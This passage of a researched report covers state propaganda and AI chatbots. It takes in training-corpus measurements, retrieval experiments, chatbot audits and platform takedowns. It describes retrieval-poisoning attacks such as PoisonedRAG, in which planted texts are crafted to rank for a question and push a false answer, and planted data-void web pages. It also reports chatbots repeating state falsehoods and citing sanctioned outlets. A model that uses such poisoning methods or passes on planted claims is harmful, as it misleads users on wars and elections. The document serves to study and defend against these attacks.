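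In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. It jumped again in 2024, when the number of independent pages fell sharply because their publishers had begun to block crawlers, while the number of controlled pages changed much less.

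State media made up only 0.36 per cent of English web pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025, and never much more than 0.6 per cent in between. Given the shares above, controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of the corpus, while independent state media fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. The main change was therefore the loss of text from independent outlets, which had given models another account of many of the events that controlled outlets cover. A developer can't restore that text by filtering propaganda more strictly.

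The exact figures depend on the team's use of 2025 labels for every year. Those labels moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The trend does not depend on that change, since the controlled share also rises with 2022 labels, from 33 to 82 per cent. Li and colleagues also point out that measuring state media as a share of all pages may understate its influence, since its share of news pages would be higher.

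In small languages, state media makes up much more of the available text. The last column of this table multiplies the first two to give the controlled outlets' share of all pages in the corpus.

| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state media pages | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
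| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The label "controlled" applies to every government's outlets, including American ones such as Radio Free Asia, so a Uyghur page with that label did not necessarily come from China.

State media sites supplied only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages, while 1.64 per cent of Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state text. The two corpora differ, but the gap is about what one would expect if most state wording reaches the web through other people's pages. Twelve per cent of the matching CulturaX documents came from known government and news sites, which is also about 0.2 per cent of all Chinese documents in CulturaX.

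Governments also differ in how much they write for foreigners. A sample about Russia and Ukraine contained 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. A program grouped the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of them contained facts from the Russian side only. Many of these topics, such as Edward Snowden's asylum and the civil war in Libya, had little to do with Ukraine. Other English-language media covered those events too, so the topics are not necessarily data voids. But they show how a state that publishes widely can supply its own version of events on which its opponent has published nothing.

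### Retrieval from state media

Li and colleagues also tested how state media articles affect a model's answers when supplied with the question. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. For example, they asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English who owns Crimea. A retrieval program found the state media articles closest in meaning to each question and gave them to one of four models, which had to choose a country.

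In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media and a question in Ukrainian retrieved only Ukrainian state media. The answers diverged, each moving towards the claims of the country whose language the user had chosen. The effect was strongest with articles that the outlets had written in English for foreigners. The team measured the gap by comparing how often answers agreed with Wikipedia when the question was in the language of the country that controls a territory and when it was in another claimant's language. With the English articles, the relative difference exceeded 100 per cent for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The experiment could not determine whether this was because outlets take a harder line when they write for foreigners or because models are more easily swayed by English text.

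In the other version, the program searched the state media of all the claimants together. The models' answers varied less across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least often. Across both versions, retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests, raised it in 2 and made little difference in the rest. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 tests, which is expected because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

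These tests show how a model behaves when state media is its only source, which is close to the situation in a data void or a small language. They don't measure how often real chatbots face that situation, which depends heavily on what a search engine selects from the whole web. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election, attributed the differences in exposure to hostile-state sources mainly to the assistants' retrieval practices, because exposure did not rise as the vote approached.

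## Audits of chatbots that search the web

Researchers audit a chatbot by asking it about claims they know to be false or doubtful and then grading its answers. For chatbots that search the web, published failure rates range from 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. Much of the difference comes from which questions the auditors ask and whether they fail an answer that repeats a false claim but adds a warning.

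The best-known audit is by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the company reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 per cent of answers. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5 per cent for four chatbots. In 2026 NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on another audit, in which six chatbots debunked about three quarters of false claims from Russia, China and Iran, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The Global Disinformation Index commissioned tests of two models on subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. In *Russia benefitting from Data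 Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it reports that both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of answers.

| Audit | Date | Questions | Chatbots | A claim repeated with a warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Published March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each phrased three ways (450 answers) | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Copilot and Gemini | Counts as a failure | 33% repeated, 48% debunked, 18% no real answer |
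| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 questions, each asked 32 times (416 answers) | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | Not a failure unless the chatbot confirms the claim | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 15 state falsehoods, each phrased two ways (180 answers) | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI | Usually "muddled", which does not count as a debunk | About 75% debunked |
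| GDI | Published October 2026 | Questions on chosen data voids (128 answers per model on contested or false claims) | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Counts as repeated, then graded separately | 70% and 71% repeated |

### One village and four kinds of answer

In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. GDI says they had not taken it. Russian state media reported the announcement but mainstream outlets did not, so anyone who searched for the village found mostly the Russian version.

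Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, gave eight different answers when asked "Did Russia take control of Volnoye" eight times. GDI sorted the answers into four kinds. A "clean" answer reported no evidence that Russia had taken the village and noted that the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that maps the front line, did not list it among recent losses. A "flagged" answer reported the ministry's claim and warned that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains. A "no judgment" answer attributed the claim to the ministry without a warning. The last kind stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.

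The other audits would have graded these answers differently. The table applies their published rules to the same four answers.

| Mistral's answer | GDI | NewsGuard, 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not repeated | Debunk | Not supporting | Debunk |
| Flagged | Repeated | Misinformation | Not supporting | Muddled |
| No judgment | Repeated | Misinformation | Unclear | Probably a complete failure |
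| Presented as true | Repeated | Misinformation | Supporting | Complete failure |

The flagged answer is hard to judge because a careful journalist with the same search results might have written something similar. The ministry did make the claim, and nobody independent had confirmed it. Claude Sonnet 5 gave such an answer, quoting the ministry, naming the Russian state outlets Sputnik and TASS as its sources for the claim, and adding that it could not find confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. GDI counts that answer in its 70 per cent, although it says that citing a state source need not be a problem if the chatbot names the source and gives the context.

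The two models differ much more on GDI's finer grades than on its headline figure. The next table shows each grade as a share of all answers on contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judgment | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

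If only the last row counts as failure, Claude's failure rate falls from 70 to 20 per cent and Mistral's from 71 to 34. These rates are still high, but they are in the range of the other audits, and GDI chose questions that chatbots were likely to answer badly.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting warnings as failures, but this probably explains only a small part of the 33 per cent. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that in an earlier NewsGuard audit, in June 2024, of claims from a different Russian network, 152 of 570 answers stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Counting only the 152 as failures would have lowered the failure rate from 32 to 27 per cent, a small change because chatbots rarely added a warning then. In GDI's tests, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it,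 so the same rule now makes a large difference.

Mistral's eight different answers also show that asking each question only once can be misleading. Alyukov and colleagues measured how much answers vary by comparing separate sessions of the same chatbot. On average, two Gemini sessions differed in whether they supported a false claim 17 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other three chatbots.

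### Leading questions and obscure ones

NewsGuard asked chatbots about each claim in three ways. It asked whether the claim was true ("innocent"), asked for details as if the claim were true ("leading"), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The malign prompts, a third of the audit, measure whether a propagandist can use a chatbot as a writing tool. That has little to do with whether planted pages mislead a person who wants to know what happened.

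The leading questions also worked. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine. According to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post about such audits, NewsGuard told Swiss reporters that it wrote its prompts so that the chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood, and declined to release them all. Keeping the prompts secret prevents companies from correcting only the answers to the test questions, but also means nobody else can repeat the audit. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in high failure rates.

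Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's questions. They added three about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five that matched details found only in Pravda articles, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. They tested the chatbots on all 13 questions in both Manchester and Bern.

None of the 96 answers on the widely debunked claims referred to a Pravda site, but 34 of the 320 answers to the narrower questions did (11 per cent). NewsGuard had found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of its 450 answers (12 per cent). The two audits therefore roughly agree on how often Pravda pages turn up when the question is obscure enough, but they differ in how the chatbots used those pages. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned the user in some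 way. The rest presented the Pravda version as one side of conflicting reports, which might still serve a propagandist's purpose.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the references to the Pravda network were in Copilot's answers.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the references better than LLM grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda pages would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They also point out that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it, which suggests that it isn't seeking out data voids.

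The first argument is weaker than it looks, because successful grooming and accidental data voids would produce much the same pattern. A groomer whose pages cannot outrank Reuters would still succeed wherever Reuters has published nothing. A publisher that posts enough can also fill many voids by chance, without looking for them. Some operations create their own voids by inventing a scandal, such as the false claim, included in NewsGuard's audit, that Zelensky had spent €14.2 million of Western aid on a retreat once frequented by Hitler. Lawfare treats both explanations as true of different cases, with some falsehoods entering search results after wide repetition and others planted there for the models. The 416 answers do show that, in April 2025, the large volume of Pravda articles had not displaced good coverage where it existed.

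### Changes over time

NewsGuard's figures are hard to compare across audits, although it has repeated the audits often enough to suggest a trend. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24 per cent failure rate on Pravda claims and, unlike in March, counts refusals to answer as failures. By the same rule, the March figure would have been 52 per cent. Either the chatbots improved very quickly or the result depends heavily on which claims the auditors pick.

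NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 per cent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, as more of them gained web search. Among the questions they answered, the failure rate rose from about 26 to 35 per cent, which is a real deterioration but well short of a doubling. Search lets a chatbot answer questions about this week's events that it would otherwise have to decline, but it may repeat this week's propaganda instead of answering correctly.

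Individual questions also get easier for chatbots over time. In an informal test published by an Australian university, UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two claims, including the one about Truth Social, that had fooled several chatbots in NewsGuard's March audit. By then NewsGuard's debunking had been online for months. Companies also respond directly to audits. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed on, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

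### Chatbots compared with search engines

The NPR audit compared chatbots with search engines, because a person who does not ask a chatbot about a rumour will probably type it into a search engine. NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One was that Ukraine had shelled a historic monastery that Russia had in fact hit. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each claim, but no malign prompts, and put the questions to six chatbots in English.

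NPR graded an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met none of these criteria was a complete failure, and one that met only some was muddled. Meta AI gave a muddled answer when asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

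For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test favored the search engines, because a reader may open only the first link, but the chatbots still failed less often. Both linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate.

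The summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than either. They debunked most of the claims overall, but left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary links below them did. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, Bing's summaries failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Far more people may see these summaries than ask a chatbot about the news, since Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and its users cannot turn them off. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and that people rarely type such questions.

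### Scarce sources and published fact-checks

The supply of reliable pages may explain much of this variation. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. GDI selected for this condition, which helps explain why its figures are the highest. Wack's finding is also consistent with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which models that could read only state media moved towards the state's position on disputed territories.

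Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers on such questions once the articles enter its training data. A fact-check therefore gives chatbots something to find within hours when they search, and may also teach later models that the claim is false, even when they do not search. States can plant claims through training data, and their opponents could correct those claims the same way, provided that fact-checkers allow crawlers to copy their work.

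*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models did well when they received a curated set of fact-checks. The paper urges caution about relying on ordinary chatbots for fact-checking, even those that search and reason at length, and recommends that search tools give priority to fact-checks. The models could evidently use good evidence when they had it, so a large part of the problem was finding it.

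However, fact-checkers cannot write about everything a state publishes. The defence ministry's daily announcements alone could contain dozens of claims like the one about Volnoye, and each takes far longer to check than to issue.

### The first day of a fake video

Even a claim that fact-checkers are certain to investigate goes unrebutted for a few hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

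The next morning NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had made such an accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, so a user who did not open the links would have thought the claim better sourced than it was. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections a month earlier.

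The case is good evidence that a covert operation can reach chatbots within a day during an election, but poor evidence of how often that happens, because NewsGuard was looking for failures and other false claims may not have reached chatbots. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the account and used to direct the American intelligence centre on foreign influence, thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them. A video made for voters on X would have ended up in search results anyway.

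The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots began answering correctly within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer. Even a few days may be too long for an error to last in the final week of an election campaign.

### Audits that count citations

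Some audits record which sites a chatbot cites, either instead of checking whether its answer is right or in addition to it. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer can cite propaganda to refute it, as many did in Alyukov and colleagues' study.

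*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group based in London, also measured how often chatbots cite Russian state media. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, reports that the rate was 28.5 per cent for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, and 10 per cent or less for questions about war crimes and refugees. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often when the question had a manipulative slant, perhaps because it turns slanted questions into slanted searches.

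A July 2026 report from Demos, a British think tank, combined the two approaches. It concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, French and German for models from five companies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence for one of the claims, that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

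Of about 3,000 answers, 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6 per cent endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. The failure rate is either 17 or 48 per cent, depending on whether a chatbot has a duty to warn users about its sources. OpenAI objected that GPT-4.1 Mini was a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product.

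Demos thinks the foundation configured its pages for machines to read. Miller (2026), the report's lead author, says in the summary *AI Manipulation* that 98 per cent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin replies that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and that Demos's own web page has it too. If that is right, the setting is no better evidence of intent than the sitemap on the English-language Pravda site.

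Counting citations can also miss a chatbot's real sources. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's analysts had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

### A trial of blocking known sites

If propaganda reaches a chatbot's answers through known websites, one remedy is to remove those sites from its search results. For this reason, DFRLab considers poisoned retrieval easier to deal with than poisoned training data. GDI tested this remedy on Claude with a list of 191 sites.

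The list changed the search results as intended. Sites on it turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the answers agreed with the contested claims about as often with the list as without it, in 10 of 34 cases under one condition and 13 of 34 under the other. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference between those figures has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit or some harm.

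Blocking listed sites will probably change chatbots' answers less than it changes their sources, because the same claims usually also appear on sites that no list contains. The Insider describes how ChatGPT, in three languages, cited an RT article that a website in Azerbaijan had reprinted, and Waight and colleagues found that most Chinese state wording on the web appears on pages outside known government and news sites. NewsGuard made a similar prediction about Pravda, whose operators keep adding domains and whose claims remain available from the outlets it copies. Blocking sites also doesn't supply other sources to replace them. If the only pages about Volnoye repeat the ministry's claims, the pages that remain after most are removed will still repeat those claims.

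In NPR's audit, by contrast, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may have caused the failures, or questions with few good sources may have led to both more citations of state media and more errors, so the pattern does not show that a blocklist would help. A larger version of GDI's trial, with hundreds of matched questions, could settle whether it would.

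Blocking can at least control what a chatbot fetches on request. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots to summarise and quote Russian outlets that the EU has banned. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Users who ask for RT by name already know what they are getting, so blocking these requests serves more to enforce sanctions than to prevent deception.

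### Controlled attacks on retrieval

Audits observe only what is already on the web, so they cannot easily show how much text an attacker needs to plant, but experiments can. The standard early example is PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means a model's use of fetched documents. The attacker chose a question and a false answer, then wrote short texts with two parts. The first part made the search program likely to select the text, and in the simplest version it was just the question. The second part would lead a model to give the false answer.

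*I can make your LLM believe what I want* describes an attack that succeeded 97 per cent of the time with five such texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The attacker did not need access to the search program's internals. As with backdoors in pretraining, the size of the clean collection gave little protection, in this case because the model reads only the few texts that rank highest for the question.

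The experiment assumed that the attacker could put texts straight into the collection, and its search program ranked them by similarity of meaning. A web search engine also ranks pages by links, site reputation and signs of spam, so a page that consists of a question and a false answer may never rank high enough to be retrieved. The 97 per cent therefore measures how often the models of the time gave the false answer once the attacker's texts had been retrieved.

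*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tests chatbots that search the web, which is closer to real conditions. The researchers invented 56 subjects on which no information existed and used ChatGPT to write a web page for each. One page used the 2026 Singapore Airshow to spread the claim that small aircraft are always red. Others supplied details for made-up conspiracies. The researchers discarded any that resembled real harmful rumours, such as those about hidden side effects of vaccines, or that were not obviously fabricated.

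Each page contained invented names that appear nowhere else, such as the "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". The team also recorded ChatGPT's answers before the pages existed. If a later answer mentions the AeroColor study, that detail must have come from the planted page or a copy of it. This design is less realistic, since nobody has a reason to publish a rebuttal about red aircraft, but it identifies the source of an answer, which the audits above cannot do.

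### Training, search and the number of people who ask

When a chatbot repeats an old rumour about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it may have just found the rumour on the web or learned it in pretraining. A citation does not show which, because a model can write an answer from memory and attach a link that agrees with it. This is flyingpenguin's main objection to the Demos report, and it also applies to NewsGuard's 2025 audit. The fix depends on where the rumour came from, because blocking a page does not undo what a model has already learned.

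Recent claims are easier to trace. A model whose training ended before October 2026 cannot have learned about the Talarico video in pretraining, so search must have supplied it. The same probably holds for Volnoye and for many of NPR's claims. For older claims, auditors could ask each question twice, once with search on and once with it off.

Training still affects what a model does with the pages it finds. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language scored 60 models on 75 questions about Russian propaganda. According to gentic.news, the models had no web search. Anthropic's Claude models came top and Mistral's were in the bottom third. GDI ranked the two companies' models in the same order for flagging dubious claims found by search. A model that has learned to challenge Russian claims may also challenge new ones it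 finds online. A Claude model judged the benchmark and could have favoured other Claude models, although human experts on disinformation validated the judging.

The other unknown is how often people ask such questions. The number of users whom a planted page misleads in a month is roughly

$$N \times p_{\text{ask}} \times p_{\text{fail}}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions that users put to the chatbot, $p_{\text{ask}}$ is the share that concern the planted claim, and $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of those that get a misleading answer which the user believes. Audits estimate only part of the last term. Alyukov and colleagues expect the middle one to be tiny, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and they want AI companies to publish aggregate data on what people ask. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters*, from the UK AI Security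 Institute, describes a large study of how people in Britain use AI to learn about politics and current affairs. Such studies are a better guide than audits to ordinary use, but a question about one fabricated scandal would be too rare to show up in most of them.

A state can also raise $p_{\text{ask}}$ by giving people a reason to ask. Hardly anyone would ask a chatbot about Volnoye unprompted, but the operation that planted the answer also raised the question through the Talarico video, and some of the 850,000 people who saw the video presumably wanted to check it.

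## What platform reports show about state influence operations

Many of the operations that plant text where chatbots may find it also run fake accounts on social media, where companies have spent longer looking for them. Facebook, now Meta, first reported on a covert Russian campaign in September 2017, and OpenAI has reported on similar groups among ChatGPT's users since 2024. These reports describe what state-backed operators do after a defender catches them, which nobody has yet been able to observe for data poisoning.

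### From a first lead to the removal of a network

An investigation starts with a lead, such as a cluster of accounts flagged by an automated system, a researcher's article, or a tip from the police. A tip from another company led Meta to a network run by the Pakistani military's public relations wing, according to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026).

Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same operators, using technical traces and patterns of behaviour, such as which accounts comment on one another's posts. They do not judge whether the posts are true. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers how accounts operate, so the company can remove a network that mostly shares genuine news articles, as one Russian network in Africa did.

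In one Iranian case that Meta describes in detail, the operators began on X in 2024 and later opened 294 Instagram accounts, mostly to reach Americans. A few "creators" posed as people such as a political scientist and a women's rights activist, and a larger ring of "amplifiers" liked and shared their posts. The operators used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real internet address, but the accounts shared enough infrastructure and habits that Meta could connect them and trace them to people in Iran. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts, but Meta saw negligible engagement from real communities.

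Attribution, or establishing who is behind a network, can take years longer than finding the network. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) names a sanctioned Iranian propaganda group as the operator of Endless Mayfly, a campaign that had been running since 2013. Contractors make attribution harder. In 2026 Meta removed a network in France and Spain whose operators seemed to be freelancers working for Russians. But mistakes or shared suppliers can also reveal who an operator is. Two Russian organisations, for example, exposed a link between their campaigns by hiring the same contractor.

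Once Meta has mapped a network, it removes the accounts, Pages and advertisements together. It publishes technical indicators, such as web addresses, on the code-sharing site GitHub, passes leads to other companies and the police, and gives vetted researchers access to the removed posts. Meta now also uses the web addresses to filter the data its AI systems use. In December 2025, it said it was blocking the Pravda network's sites from its AI training data and retrieval. By August 2026, it was also filtering out content from known influence operations and sources linked to espionage. Meta has not published how much planted text these filters stop.

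The last stage is watching for the network's return. The Iranian operators soon opened new Instagram accounts, but they gave up the elaborate personas and mostly posted comments. Some of the new accounts did almost nothing, and Meta thinks the operators were saving them for later. Automated systems caught some of the accounts and staff removed the rest. Rosen (2023), Meta's security chief, reports in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that accounts linked to a removed operation tried to join Threads within 24 hours of its launch.

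### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company financed by the Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, paid its staff to pose as Americans online. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed about 470 linked accounts and Pages, which had bought roughly $100,000 of advertising. Facebook later estimated that the IRA's posts may have appeared in the feeds of 126 million Americans over two years. No later operation described here is known to have reached nearly as many people on Facebook.

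American prosecutors charged the IRA in February 2018, and the Treasury sanctioned it a month later. In April Facebook removed another 273 accounts and Pages, most of them in Russian. The IRA's associates then changed their methods. In March 2020 Facebook removed a network that people in Ghana and Nigeria ran on behalf of individuals in Russia, though apparently not all of them knew this. Its Instagram accounts had about 265,000 followers. Six months later, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two Pages promoting Peace Data, a fake news site that had hired real freelance journalists. They had about 14,000 followers.

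Some of the people around the IRA may have carried on its work despite sanctions, criminal charges, the company's closure in 2023 and Prigozhin's death. Meta's August *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network of 41 accounts, Pages and groups that targeted countries including Moldova and the Central African Republic. Some of the people behind it had previously been suspected of ties to the IRA. The network had about 64,600 followers and had spent $27,600 on advertisements.

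In a study published in 2023, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues tested whether Russian posts changed Americans' minds before the 2016 election. They compared survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the Russian posts that had appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They studied only Twitter, and a survey of that size could miss a small effect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the IRA influenced all 126 million of its potential viewers.

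### Spamouflage

Spamouflage is a Chinese operation that posts very large amounts of material praising the government and attacking its critics. Researchers have tracked it since 2019. In August 2023 Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and found it active on more than 50 platforms and forums. Meta's removals included 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*.

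More than half a million accounts had followed at least one of Spamouflage's Pages or groups, according to Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta 'Spamouflage' Accounts*, but this figure greatly overstates the real audience. Meta found that the operators had probably acquired some Pages from commercial spammers, along with fake followers in countries the operation was not targeting. According to DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* (2023), Ben Nimmo, who then led Meta's threat intelligence, called Spamouflage the largest known covert influence operation, "though unsuccessful".

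The operators continued their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. They also mentioned a website that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024.

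In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, and the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtags and found memes and videos on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. No YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

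The same status report gives rare evidence about takedowns from the attacker's side. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. This is better evidence that removals work quickly than a platform's own report would be, because an operator has little reason to exaggerate losses to a superior.

### Doppelgänger

The Russian operation Doppelgänger copies the designs of real news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*, fills the copies with false articles, and advertises those articles on social media. In September 2022 Meta removed more than 1,600 Facebook accounts and 700 Pages that had spent about $105,000 on advertising but had only about 4,000 followers. Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency (SDA).

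By August 2023 Doppelgänger had added Israel and the United States to its original targets of France, Germany and Ukraine. Meta had blocked thousands of the operation's web domains, and Rosen called it the most aggressively persistent Russian operation the company had removed since 2017. The EU sanctioned the organisers, SDA and Structura, in July 2023, the US Treasury did so in March 2024, and the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that September. In January 2025 FDD reported that Doppelgänger had expanded to Bluesky, a smaller social network.

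Seizing 32 domains could disrupt the operation but not disable it, because domains are cheap to replace. Meta has proposed changes to the domain name system that would make impersonation more expensive. These changes would give the owners of imitated brands stronger legal remedies and reward firms that help investigators.

By late 2024 the operators had simplified their method on Meta's services. They ran huge numbers of advertisements that showed an image with a few words and no link. Meta says it blocks most of these before anyone sees them. The advertisements stopped suddenly in late January 2026, and Meta does not explain why. They resumed in March with Hungary as a new target ahead of its election, and by late May the operation had returned to France and Germany.

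SDA and the state-linked organisation ANO Dialog meanwhile ran smaller, more carefully disguised campaigns. One posed as local media in Armenia before the June 2026 election. Another published opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and advertised the results as statistics. Blocking the crude advertisements may have pushed the organisers towards methods that are harder to detect, but it also made them spend more effort on each campaign. The three smaller campaigns for which Meta gives figures each had only about 1,000 to 20,000 followers.

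Exposure can also help an operation's managers. After journalists obtained internal files from SDA in 2024, the disinformation historian Thomas Rid argued that the company had used Western reports about its campaigns to convince its funders that the campaigns were working. A platform report that warns the public may therefore also help a contractor get its budget renewed.

### Operations seen through ChatGPT

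Social media companies see logins and posts, while OpenAI sees drafts, instructions and sometimes internal reports. OpenAI and Meta combine these views by sharing leads. In early 2026 OpenAI banned a Russian user after a lead from Meta, and a few months later a lead from OpenAI helped Meta find a different Russian network.

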